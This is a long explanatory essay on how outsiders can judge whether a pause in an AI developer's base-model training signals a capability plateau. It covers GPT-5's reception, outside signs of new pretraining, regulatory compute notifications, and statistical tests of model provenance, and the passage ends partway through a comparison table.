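# Does a lull in model training mean AI capability has plateaued? How to judge from outside

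## What a training lull is, and why people read it as a plateau

A training lull is a period in which an AI developer completes no base model better than its last one. The base model is the large neural network underneath a chatbot or coding assistant, before the developer trains it to follow instructions. For years, most progress came from new base models. Each of OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times the scale of the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and each could do things its predecessor could not. So when a developer keeps launching products but goes a long time without a better base model, many observers conclude that AI capability has plateaued.

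People who read a lull as a plateau may sometimes be right. But a lull concerns one company's training runs, while a plateau is a lasting slowdown in improvements to the best available capability across all developers. Inferring a plateau from a lull takes several steps, and some of them are unreliable.

### How developers turn text into a product

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The developer feeds a network a very large body of text and code, and the network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers measure its predictions by their loss, also known as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Pretraining produces what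 is called the base model.

Post-training covers all the training after that. Some of it is fine-tuning on examples of good answers. A growing part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems and write code at this stage, among other skills, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Fine-tuning and RL both change the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

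Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers, can also raise capability a great deal without any change in the base model. A reasoning model uses more of it by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before it commits to an answer. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such reasoning leaves the pretraining loss unchanged.

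Ordinary software also runs around the model without changing its weights. A router sends each request to one of several existing models, and an orchestration layer calls a model many times and returns one result. Roughly, according to Raschka (2026) in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the tools, prompts and budget around the model) lets it apply the knowledge.

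### Lull, release gap, plateau

People who say AI is "slowing down" often conflate three situations: a developer has not trained a better base model, a developer has not released anything, or the field's best results have stopped improving. Any of these can happen without the others.

OpenAI provides an example of a training lull. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's figures as showing that its pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5, which came between them. OpenAI kept releasing models throughout. Over the same years, the frontier, meaning the best result from any developer, began to advance faster. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of notes, nostalgebraist (2024) dates the change to mid-to-late 2024, when the best scores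 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising roughly twice as fast. The ECI is a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. OpenAI's own models drove the faster rise.

A gap between releases can occur without a lull in training, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* relates a later account by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company held the model back from February to June 2026. For those four months, Anthropic had a better model than the wider public could use. The company's progress had not stalled. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's ECI trend had been rising about twice as fast as before since late 2025.

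Frontier capability can also stay nearly flat while companies are still training new models. Competitors took a year to catch up with GPT-4, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. They trained and released models during that year, but the best available capability stayed close to GPT-4's level. Progress then picked up again, so anyone who had announced a plateau at the end of that year would have been wrong.

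### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. At the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a model that could write whole pieces of software on demand. According to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 differed from earlier versions because it combined a fast model for ordinary questions, a reasoning model for hard ones, and a router to choose between them. Goldman (2025) noted in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had expected a single model trained from scratch.

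The launch went badly. TechTalks' *OpenAI's GPT-5* (2025) reported that users complained the router too often picked the weaker model. More than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring back the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), Altman promised to adjust the router's decisions, and OpenAI planned to show users which model had answered them. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming."

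Several people drew conclusions about OpenAI's training from the product. Aiden Chaoyang He, an AI researcher and company founder whom Goldman quoted, wrote that OpenAI could not train a very large model and had fallen back on a router. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told her that the capacity of single models was saturating. The University of Edinburgh's August 2025 essay *GPT-5* treated the router as the main innovation and speculated that the "Thinking" model might be little more than existing models queried repeatedly. It concluded that the release might be an admission that large language models could not improve much further.

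Newport made a more careful version of this argument in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that returns to pretraining had diminished some time after GPT-4, and that companies had turned to post-training to keep reporting progress. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He thought the resulting models did better on particular benchmarks but didn't make the broad leaps of earlier generations.

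The fullest reply at the time was Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. It mainly argued that people were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with technology from before the generative AI boom. It also blamed saturated benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86, which left GPT-5 little room to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with more room for improvement, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8 percent and GPT-5 solved 65.

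Obsolete also cited time horizons from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task (in skilled-human time) a model can complete at a given success rate. At 50 percent success, the time horizon was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. Obsolete accepted that a 33-fold gain followed by a 27-fold gain suggested a relative slowdown, but this probably conceded too much, because the second gain took less time. The first took 34 months, a doubling every 6.7 months, and the second took 29 months, a doubling every 6.1 months, so on these numbers the pace had risen slightly.

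People disagreed about GPT-5 partly because they were using different models under the same name. Mowshowitz recorded at the time, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, that many users reported nearly all the improvement was in the Thinking and Pro versions, so anyone the router left with the basic model saw little of it.

The critics judged the base model well. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and the loss figures OpenAI later published are consistent with that estimate. The critics were much less accurate about what this meant for capability. The defenders' evidence also had a gap, because an average over 29 months cannot reveal a slowdown in the last five or six.

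### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in order, the reasoning from lull to plateau goes like this:

1. The developer has trained no new base model. Outside signs of training bear on this, and so do statistical tests of whether two models share a base; the enquiry starts with these.
2. New products are therefore repackaging of the old model. To check this, one has to separate what routers and prompt chains add from what further training adds.
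3. Repackaging soon runs out. OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2026 tests this directly, and the cause of a lull affects how long a developer must live off its old base.
4. So capability will level off. This calls for measurement of the frontier itself, and then for a judgement about how far a release gap should move a forecast.

The argument first goes wrong at the "therefore" in premise 2, because "repackaging" can mean adding a router, which changes no weights, or months of reinforcement learning, which changes them a lot. Showing that the base model is old is therefore not enough to show that the released model is old.

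There is a reasonable case for premise 3. Pachocki himself describes everything after pretraining as eliciting capabilities already latent in the base model. If he is right, a fixed base has a ceiling that post-training must eventually reach. But nobody knew in 2025 how high that ceiling was, so the critics could not show that post-training would reach it soon. The conclusion also requires every other developer to stall, or at least fail to pull ahead, and one company's lull cannot establish that.

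### Rival explanations of a lull

People who agree that a developer's base models have stopped improving can still disagree about the reason, and the reasons point to different futures.

Newport and You argue that pretraining is close to exhausted. Their strongest evidence is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with far more compute than GPT-4 and released in February 2025. Understanding AI thought this was the model everyone had expected to be called GPT-5, and that its results were too disappointing for the name. Raschka argues that pretraining never plateaued and just became boring compared with reasoning models. Later evidence supports him. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Toby Ord suspects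 a measurement artifact in the shape of that curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a different reason in 2025: effort had moved from pretraining to reasoning training. Reasoning training still offered many gains for little compute, and further pretraining would be delayed until reasoning gains took as much compute as pretraining gains. A lull of this kind results from a choice about where to use compute.

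The developer may also want a bigger model but be unable to make one yet. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the next hundredfold step would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, puts more weight on failed runs, and thinks OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining before it fixed the problems in 2026. gw treats this as the leading explanation but does not claim to know it is true.

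The gap may also be ordinary variation in the time between releases. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, a longer wait than the one for GPT-5, and no plateau followed.

A lull can be deliberate. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January to improve security and alignment first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) both relayed the news. The company had released two new models on 9 November. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, so outsiders have only the company's word that there was a delay.

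### A definition that could turn out false

If any disappointing launch can count as a plateau, the claim is impossible to refute. A usable definition needs a measure, a size and a duration. Here is one: **a plateau has occurred if, over 18 months, the highest ECI score of any developer's publicly available model rises at less than half its average rate over the preceding two years.**

The threshold of one half requires a change about as large as the one in 2024, when the slope doubled, which observers were able to detect. The rule uses 18 months because progress stalled in the year after GPT-4, and a 12-month rule could have counted that stall as a plateau.

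If the frontier had been gaining 10 ECI points a year, the old trend would add 15 points in 18 months, and a plateau would mean a gain of less than 7.5. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. By that rule, models could nearly triple the length of task they can complete and still count as having plateaued. A claim that a plateau began in August 2025 could not be confirmed until February 2027, though a model that passed the threshold earlier would refute it.

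The definition would fail if every developer held back its best model at once, because public scores would flatten while capability kept rising. Naam objects more fundamentally that benchmarks are the wrong thing to measure. He calculates that on real research work inside OpenAI, models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, some 33 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. Usefulness at work could therefore level off while the ECI kept climbing, and anyone who means that by "plateau" has to name a different measure and say in advance what result would prove them wrong.

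## Outside signs that a developer has stopped training base models

Developers rarely say whether a new product has a new base model, so outsiders have to infer it from what the company publishes, builds and spends. Most of these signs can change without a new base model or stay the same when there is one, so no single sign proves much, though several together can make either conclusion more likely.

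### Knowledge cut-off

The knowledge cut-off is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI lists one for each model it sells. People infer that a new release has a new base model if its cut-off is later than its predecessor's, and an old one if the date is unchanged.

An old cut-off is weak evidence of an old base model, because a developer can train a new base on old data. Reusing a pretraining dataset saves the months needed to collect and filter a new one, and makes it easier to tell whether a change to the network helped. The clearest case is GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* page gives its cut-off as 1 October 2023. OpenAI listed the same month for GPT-4o mini, a model from July 2024 that is far too small to share a base with GPT-4.5.

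A later cut-off can also wrongly suggest that a developer has trained a new base model. Neowin's *OpenAI improves STEM answers in updated GPT-4o model and increases emoji use* reported that an update moved GPT-4o's cut-off from November 2023 to June 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with new feature and new GPT-4o model* reported that OpenAI also claimed better results in maths, science and programming, though the product was still GPT-4o. A developer can achieve this by training an existing base further on newer text, which costs far less than starting over. Judged by cut-off, GPT-4.5 would seem older than the updated GPT-4o, although its base was newer and much larger.

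A new knowledge cut-off shows that the developer trained on newer text, but not whether it started from scratch. A jump of a year is better evidence of a new base model than a jump of three months, because the additional text takes more training to absorb. A difference of a few weeks isn't evidence, since sources can differ by that much for the same model. Microsoft's *OpenAI gpt-5.1* listing gives October 2024 for GPT-5.1, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* page gives 30 September.

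Asking a model for its training cut-off can produce misleading answers. BGR's *GPT-4o Is The Best ChatGPT Model, But It Has One Weakness* reports that in GPT-4o's launch week, the model gave its cut-off as September 2021 on Monday and May 2023 on Friday. The older GPT-4 answered December 2023.

### Tokenizer

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before the network processes it. Developers fix its vocabulary before pretraining, because the network learns separate weights for every token in it. Some developers publish their tokenizers. If a developer doesn't, an outsider can send the same passage to two of its models and compare how many tokens it bills for each.

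A completely new tokenizer vocabulary is strong evidence of a new base model. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, against about 100,000 for GPT-4, which suggested fresh pretraining. This isn't quite proof, since researchers have swapped tokenizers on finished models by retraining the affected layers, but a large developer has little reason to do that.

An unchanged tokenizer is almost no evidence that a developer has stopped training base models. OpenAI's public tokenizer library, tiktoken, assigns GPT-4o's vocabulary to both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and GPT-4.5 certainly involved new pretraining. A few unfamiliar tokens aren't proof of a new base model either, though treating them as proof is the more common mistake. Developers often add control tokens during post-training, for example to mark a call to an outside tool, and leave the rest of the vocabulary unchanged.

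### Price and speed

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, so on the same hardware a bigger model runs slower and costs more to serve. A sharp rise in price or drop in speed therefore suggests a bigger base model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fits this pattern well, at $75 per million input tokens compared with $2 for GPT-4.1.

A steady price is much weaker evidence that a developer has stopped training base models. Newer chips and better serving software cut costs every year, which can offset the added cost of running a larger model. A developer can also train a better base model of the same size.

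The most common mistake is to treat price as a measure of size. Willison, in *GPT-4o update*, noted that OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT and $2.50 for the regular one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Pro* page lists the same cut-off as GPT-5.2, the slowest speed rating and twelve times the price. That price need not mean a much larger network, since "pro" versions can also cost more because they work longer on each request. *GPT-4.5 (Preview)*, a page from the reseller Shopot, describes a later product, GPT-6.1 Terra Pro, as the same underlying model as GPT-6.1 Terra, run in a mode that uses far more reasoning tokens.

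Speed has the same problem. The time a user waits depends mostly on how long the model reasons. Tokens per second is a better measure, but it also varies with how busy the servers are. OpenAI's speed labels are too coarse to help, because it rates both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 "medium" although their input prices differ by a factor of 43.

A price change is stronger evidence when another sign changes with it. OpenAI's *Models* page lists GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, at $10 per million input tokens with a knowledge cut-off of 30 April 2026. That is nearly six times GPT-5.2's input price, and the cut-off is eight months later. A company with a strong product can charge more for it, but a higher price wouldn't explain the later cut-off.

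### Model cards and staff statements

A plain statement from the developer is stronger evidence than any of the signs above. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the document that reports the model's safety tests, says that GPT-4.5 "scales pre-training further". OpenAI made the same claim in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), so outsiders did not have to infer it from the model's price.

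Developers' descriptions and denials can both mislead. The system card also describes GPT-4.5 as "building on GPT-4o", and a reader who stopped there might conclude that the two shared a base. Digital Trends' *OpenAI dropped new GPT-4o, won't say what changed* (2024) quoted OpenAI describing an August 2024 update as "not a new frontier model". "Frontier model" has no fixed technical meaning, so readers could learn little from this about what training OpenAI had done.

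Developers' silence about pretraining is normal, so it should count for little. In Microsoft's listing for GPT-5.1, several entries, including the one for known limitations, contain only a note that the provider has not supplied the information. I'd still give silence some weight when a company has boasted about pretraining before, because a new and better base model is good advertising.

Staff sometimes reveal where a company is putting its effort. In Latent Space's *State of Post-Training*, a podcast recorded in December 2025, an OpenAI researcher said he had moved from pretraining data to post-training after asking himself whether he wanted to "make 3% compute efficiency wins, or change behavior by 40%". This suggests that at least one insider saw easier gains in post-training. But one person's career choice doesn't establish company policy, and OpenAI may have given his old job to somebody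 else.

### Data centres and power

Analysts also estimate what a developer could have trained from the chips it owns. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the standard formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the fraction of that peak speed the run achieves.

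The next hundredfold step after GPT-4 would have taken about 10^27 operations. On 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the run would last 117 days at 50 percent utilisation, the figure the Commission uses in its examples. It would last 195 days at 30 percent, which *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gives as a rule of thumb for training. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, so a run of this size was possible but would have been very disruptive.

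A chip shortage can make a giant new base model unlikely, but it is almost no evidence about whether a developer is training a better one of GPT-4's size. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that GPT-4 took about 25,000 of the older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as good, so OpenAI could have repeated that run in the same time with some 8,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of its fleet if most of its chips were H100s.

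New data center capacity, such as OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, which came online in 2025, makes a bigger training run possible but does not show that one has begun. Satellite photographs and power contracts show how much electricity a site can draw, not what its chips are doing. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI uses 44 percent of its compute for inference, and the rest has to cover experiments and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

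The lack of a single big site doesn't prove that a developer has stopped training base models either. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, SemiAnalysis expected Google to be able to spread gigawatt-scale training runs over several campuses in 2025. A company that can do this isn't limited by the power supply of any one campus.

### Financial disclosures

Spending is the weakest of these signs because outsiders seldom see the cost of pretraining separately. A figure for "training" or "research compute" usually also includes reinforcement learning, experiments and failed runs, which cost as much as successful ones. A jump in that figure is therefore only weak evidence of a large pretraining run, as a fall is of a pause.

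Listed companies publish more figures, but these are even broader. Transformer reported that Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025 and that Alphabet, Google's parent, had raised its capital spending plans to $85 billion. Both companies rent computing capacity to customers, so these totals are weak evidence about their own pretraining.

Flat spending doesn't show that training stayed flat, because chip prices change. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia chips just because it could threaten to buy Google's. At 30 percent off, the same budget buys 43 percent more compute. Rising spending may only mean that the company has more users to serve, and the most common mistake is to read it as evidence that a new base model is on the way.

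### What the rules count as a new model

Companies can call anything a new model, but the European Commission uses a stricter test based on pretraining. Its guidelines on the EU's AI Act treat a model's life as beginning with the "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. If OpenAI built GPT-5.1 on GPT-4o's pretraining run, the Commission would treat the two as one model, however much reinforcement learning came in between.

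A different rule applies when another company does the extra training. If that company uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model, it becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on legal duties for it. If it can't learn or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models in the Act's highest-risk class and a third of 10^23 for the rest. *EU Commission* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, stresses that this test applies only to downstream companies. It therefore can't be used to decide whether GPT-5 was a new model. On this reading, OpenAI could use ten times GPT-4o's training compute for reinforcement learning and still have the same model.

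Regulators learn things about training runs that the public doesn't. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations of training compute. Since companies allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. The notification gives the amount of compute to two significant figures and explains how the developer estimated it. If the developer disputes the high-risk classification, the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the architecture and the number of parameters. The Commission keeps all this confidential, while the public gets a summary of the training data.

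These notifications would be useful to an outsider who could see them. A new pretraining run above the threshold requires a notification, while more training on an already notified model should not. The compute figure is less useful because it combines pretraining with reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. It also omits the compute spent on a larger "parent" model when the developer trains a smaller one to imitate it. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent in the figure.

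Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to their whole lifecycle. A developer that keeps building on a base from 2024 may therefore have up to two more years to publish its data summary than one that pretrains a new base. A missing summary is weak evidence of an old base, since the developer may just be late. It was even weaker evidence in December 2025, because the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.

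### SemiAnalysis's claim about OpenAI

Patel and colleagues made a much more direct claim on 28 November 2025, in an article about Google's TPU chips, which were used to train Gemini 3. They argued that pretraining a frontier model is the hardest challenge in AI hardware. By contrast, they wrote that OpenAI's leading researchers "have not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run" since GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The claim covers only runs "broadly deployed for a new frontier model".

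OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 and released it nine months after GPT-4o, so it would be false to shorten the claim by Patel and colleagues to "OpenAI hasn't pretrained a model since GPT-4o". Whether GPT-4.5 contradicts their full claim depends on the qualifiers they used.

OpenAI did deploy GPT-4.5, but arguably it wasn't "broadly deployed". It launched as a research preview for developers and for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. Any developer willing to pay $75 per million input tokens could use it for four and a half months. TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model* reported that developers would lose access on 14 July 2025, while paying ChatGPT users would keep the preview.

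The words "new frontier model" are the stronger defence of the claim, because they exclude GPT-4.5 as OpenAI first described it. The Verge's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, warns it’s not a frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI initially said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and might do worse than its reasoning models o1 and o3-mini.

The claim covers only "successful" and "full-scale" runs that were deployed. It could still be true if OpenAI had finished a large run and shelved it because the result disappointed, trained a better base model that was too small to count as full-scale, or finished a good one that it had not yet released. Patel and colleagues present the absence of a deployed run as evidence of a technical hurdle, but a company can also decide to use its compute elsewhere. They gave no source alongside the claim. They also made it 13 days before GPT-5.2 came out, so it isn't evidence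 of what that model was built on.

### Scoring the signs in December 2025

Suppose an outsider in mid-December 2025 wanted to test the hypothesis that no OpenAI model in the series from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 used a base model clearly better than GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 isn't part of that series, so it doesn't count against the hypothesis.

The newest evidence was GPT-5.2. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 that scores 54 on ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI released it on 11 December at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, both 40 percent more than GPT-5.1's prices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives its knowledge cut-off as 31 August 2025, eleven months later than GPT-5.1's.

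A likelihood ratio is a simple way to score each sign. It is the probability of seeing the sign if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Ratios above 1 favour "no improved base", and ratios below 1 favour an improved one. **The ratios below are illustrative judgements, not measurements.**

| Sign | What an outsider could see | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
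| Cut-off of GPT-5.1 | More than a year old at release | 1.5 |
| Cut-off of GPT-5.2 | Eleven months later than GPT-5.1's | 0.5 |
| Tokenizer | GPT-5 kept GPT-4o's vocabulary | 1.1 |
| Price and speed | Far below GPT-4.5's price, despite the rise for GPT-5.2 | 1.3 |
| Model pages and staff | Emphasis on reasoning settings and professional work | 1.5 |
| Data centres and power | A hundredfold run was hard, a GPT-4-sized run easy | 1.2 |
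| Financial disclosures | No separate figure for pretraining | 1.0 |
| SemiAnalysis's claim | No broadly deployed new frontier base by late November | 2.0 |

The jump in GPT-5.2's cut-off is the best evidence against the hypothesis. Its ratio would be well below 0.5 if the question were whether OpenAI had done substantial new training, but the question is whether the base model improved, and newer data doesn't guarantee that. SemiAnalysis's claim has a ratio of only 2 because it was unsourced, predated GPT-5.2 and would still be true if OpenAI had released a better base model trained at less than full scale.

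Multiplying the ratios gives about 3.9. If the outsider began with even odds, the odds that no improved base model had shipped are now 3.9 to 1, which is a probability of 3.9 / (3.9 + 1), or about 79 percent.

That is probably too confident, because multiplying the ratios treats the signs as independent, and they aren't. SemiAnalysis may have relied partly on the same cut-offs and prices that everyone else could see, and OpenAI's prices reflect its shortage of chips. Taking the square root of the combined ratio, a crude correction that assumes half the evidence repeats the other half, lowers the probability to 66 percent. Either starting from odds of 1 to 2 instead of even odds or cutting SemiAnalysis's ratio to 1 has almost the same effect. About 70 percent is a fairer estimate.

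Most of the doubt comes from the jump in GPT-5.2's cut-off. Without it, the same multiplication would give 89 percent. An outsider could be fairly confident about GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but would want better evidence about GPT-5.2, such as a statistical test of whether it shares a base with the earlier models.

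## Statistical tests of whether two models share a base

A provenance test compares a known model, the source, with a model of uncertain origin, the suspect. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's developer trained it from scratch, so the two models are independent. The alternative is that the developer made the suspect by changing the source's weights, for example through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or compression. The tester looks for a resemblance that independent training would rarely produce.

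A false positive occurs when the tester declares an independent model related to the source. In a suspected training lull, the tester would conclude that a developer had reused its old base when it had pretrained a new one. Most of these tests come from research on copied models, where a false accusation can be harmful, so their designers keep false positives rare and accept that the tests will miss some related models. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

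A tester who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so recent methods need only the suspect model's token probabilities (the probability it assigns to each possible next token) or the text it writes. Most of these methods need much more access to the source model, which makes them hard to use on closed models.

### Traces of the training order

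A language model retains text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an independently trained model should not predict passages from late in another model's training any better than passages from early on.

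The tester samples passages from the source model's training data and records where each one appeared in the training order. They then measure the log-probability the suspect model assigns to each passage and subtract the log-probability from an unrelated reference model, because some passages are easy for any model to predict. If the suspect descends from the source, the differences should tend to be larger for passages that appeared later in training.

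Here is an example with six passages and invented numbers:

| Training position | Suspect's log-probability minus reference's | Rank of that difference | Gap between rank and position, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 5 | 1 |

The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

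Here n is the number of passages and Σd² is the sum of the last column, which is 12. So ρ = 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. To get a p-value, the tester converts ρ into a t-statistic:

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)) ≈ 1.74

With n − 2 = 4 degrees of freedom, independent models would produce a correlation at least this high about 8 percent of the time. The correlation is strong, but six passages are too few to reject independence at the usual 5 percent level.

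Real correlations are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so testers need many more passages. At ρ = 0.01, the p-value is 0.16 with 10,000 passages, 0.0008 with 100,000, and about 10⁻²³ with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the method on 41 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In 38 cases the p-value was below 10⁻⁴, and usually far below. The three misses were small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, raising their loss on pretraining data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. Six unrelated models all had p-values above 0.1, as expected. The method also exposed a mistake in the public documentation of a widely used Pythia model, which was said to have been trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed. Its p-value against the order of the original dataset was about 10⁻⁶⁰.

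Most of the test's cost comes from querying the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that testing 64 million tokens of passages, typically enough for a p-value below 0.001, would cost $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. If a provider returns only text, the tester can estimate the probabilities by sampling. On an OLMo model, 3 million passages with one sample each still gave a p-value of 0.00016.

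### Shared mistakes and word preferences

Unrelated models often give the same right answer to a question, but they are less likely to keep choosing the same unusual wrong one. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) base a test on this in *Stemma*. They divide questions into "decision regions" by which answer a model picks, and expect a descendant to inherit most of its source's regions.

To build the test, they put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the source model, each with its options in four different orders. They keep a question if the source picks the same wrong answer in most of the orders and an unrelated model seldom picks it. They rank the remaining questions, mainly by how strongly the source prefers its answer, and take the top 40. After a short calibration to find a prompt format the suspect model handles well, the suspect answers each question in all four orders, which takes 160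 queries. Its score is the share of its answers that match the source's. In one example, a model descended from Qwen-2.5-7B matched it on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model from the same company matched it on 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 open models. It detected 87.8 percent of the 98 related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent. They set the detection threshold on the same pairs they were scoring, so the false positive rate could be higher for new models. Stemma also has no exact p-value, because nobody knows in advance how often independent models will share a mistake.

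*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares models on much smaller choices. Its method, LLMPrint, takes a pair of words and searches for a string of text that makes the source slightly more likely to begin its reply with one than the other. The preference is kept slight so that an independent model could easily lean the other way. LLMPrint repeats this for 300 pairs and counts how often the suspect leans the same way as the source. It also runs the prompts on models known to be unrelated, and sets the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above their average agreement with the source.

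The LLMPrint paper tested five base models against 463 post-trained and 230 compressed suspects. LLMPrint detected 90 to 97 percent of each base's post-trained descendants with token probabilities, and 87 to 96 percent with text only. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5 percent. Finding the prompts took about 60 hours on one graphics card. Checking a suspect takes 300 queries with probabilities, or 30,000 with text only, because the tester then has to sample each prompt 100 times.

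LLMPrint did far worse in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, detecting only 7 percent of related pairs at a 1 percent false positive rate. But they ran a reduced version, with 100 word pairs and a fifth of the usual search steps, because the full one would have taken more than 240 GPU-days. Prompt format also affects detection. A rival test that compares next-token predictions detected 82 percent of related pairs when all models received plain text, but only 19 percent when some received chat-style prompts instead. Published error rates therefore may not hold for a commercial chatbot, where the tester can't see the instructions the company adds to each prompt.

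### Finding ancestors in a pool of candidates

Sometimes the tester has many candidate sources and does not know which, if any, is the suspect model's source. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, start with all the candidates and measure how far each one's responses are from the suspect's on a large set of prompts. Their null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally far from the suspect.

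To test it, they shuffle the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt and repeat this 1,000 times. If the closest real candidate is closer than the closest shuffled one in at least 95 percent of the repeats, they move it into the "provenance set" and test the remaining candidates the same way. They stop when no remaining candidate passes the test.

The method is mathematically guaranteed, with enough prompts, to produce a set that contains all the true ancestors at least 95 percent of the time. This limits how often the tester misses an ancestor, but not how often they wrongly name one. Two unrelated candidates are seldom exactly equally far from the suspect, so rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't prove descent. A model from the same family can be unusually close to the suspect just because it was trained on similar data.

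In practice, false identifications were uncommon. Qiu and colleagues built their benchmark from 455 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the set their test returned included both 96 percent of the time and had 2.1 models on average. They also ran 200 trials, half with no ancestor in the pool, and at least 97 percent of the positive results were correct. They normally used 100,000 prompts, but 15,000 were enough in the easier cases.

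The four methods compare as follows:

| Test | Needed from the source | Queries to the suspect | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Order of its training data | 100,000 to several million passages | p below 10⁻⁴ for 38 of 41 descendants |
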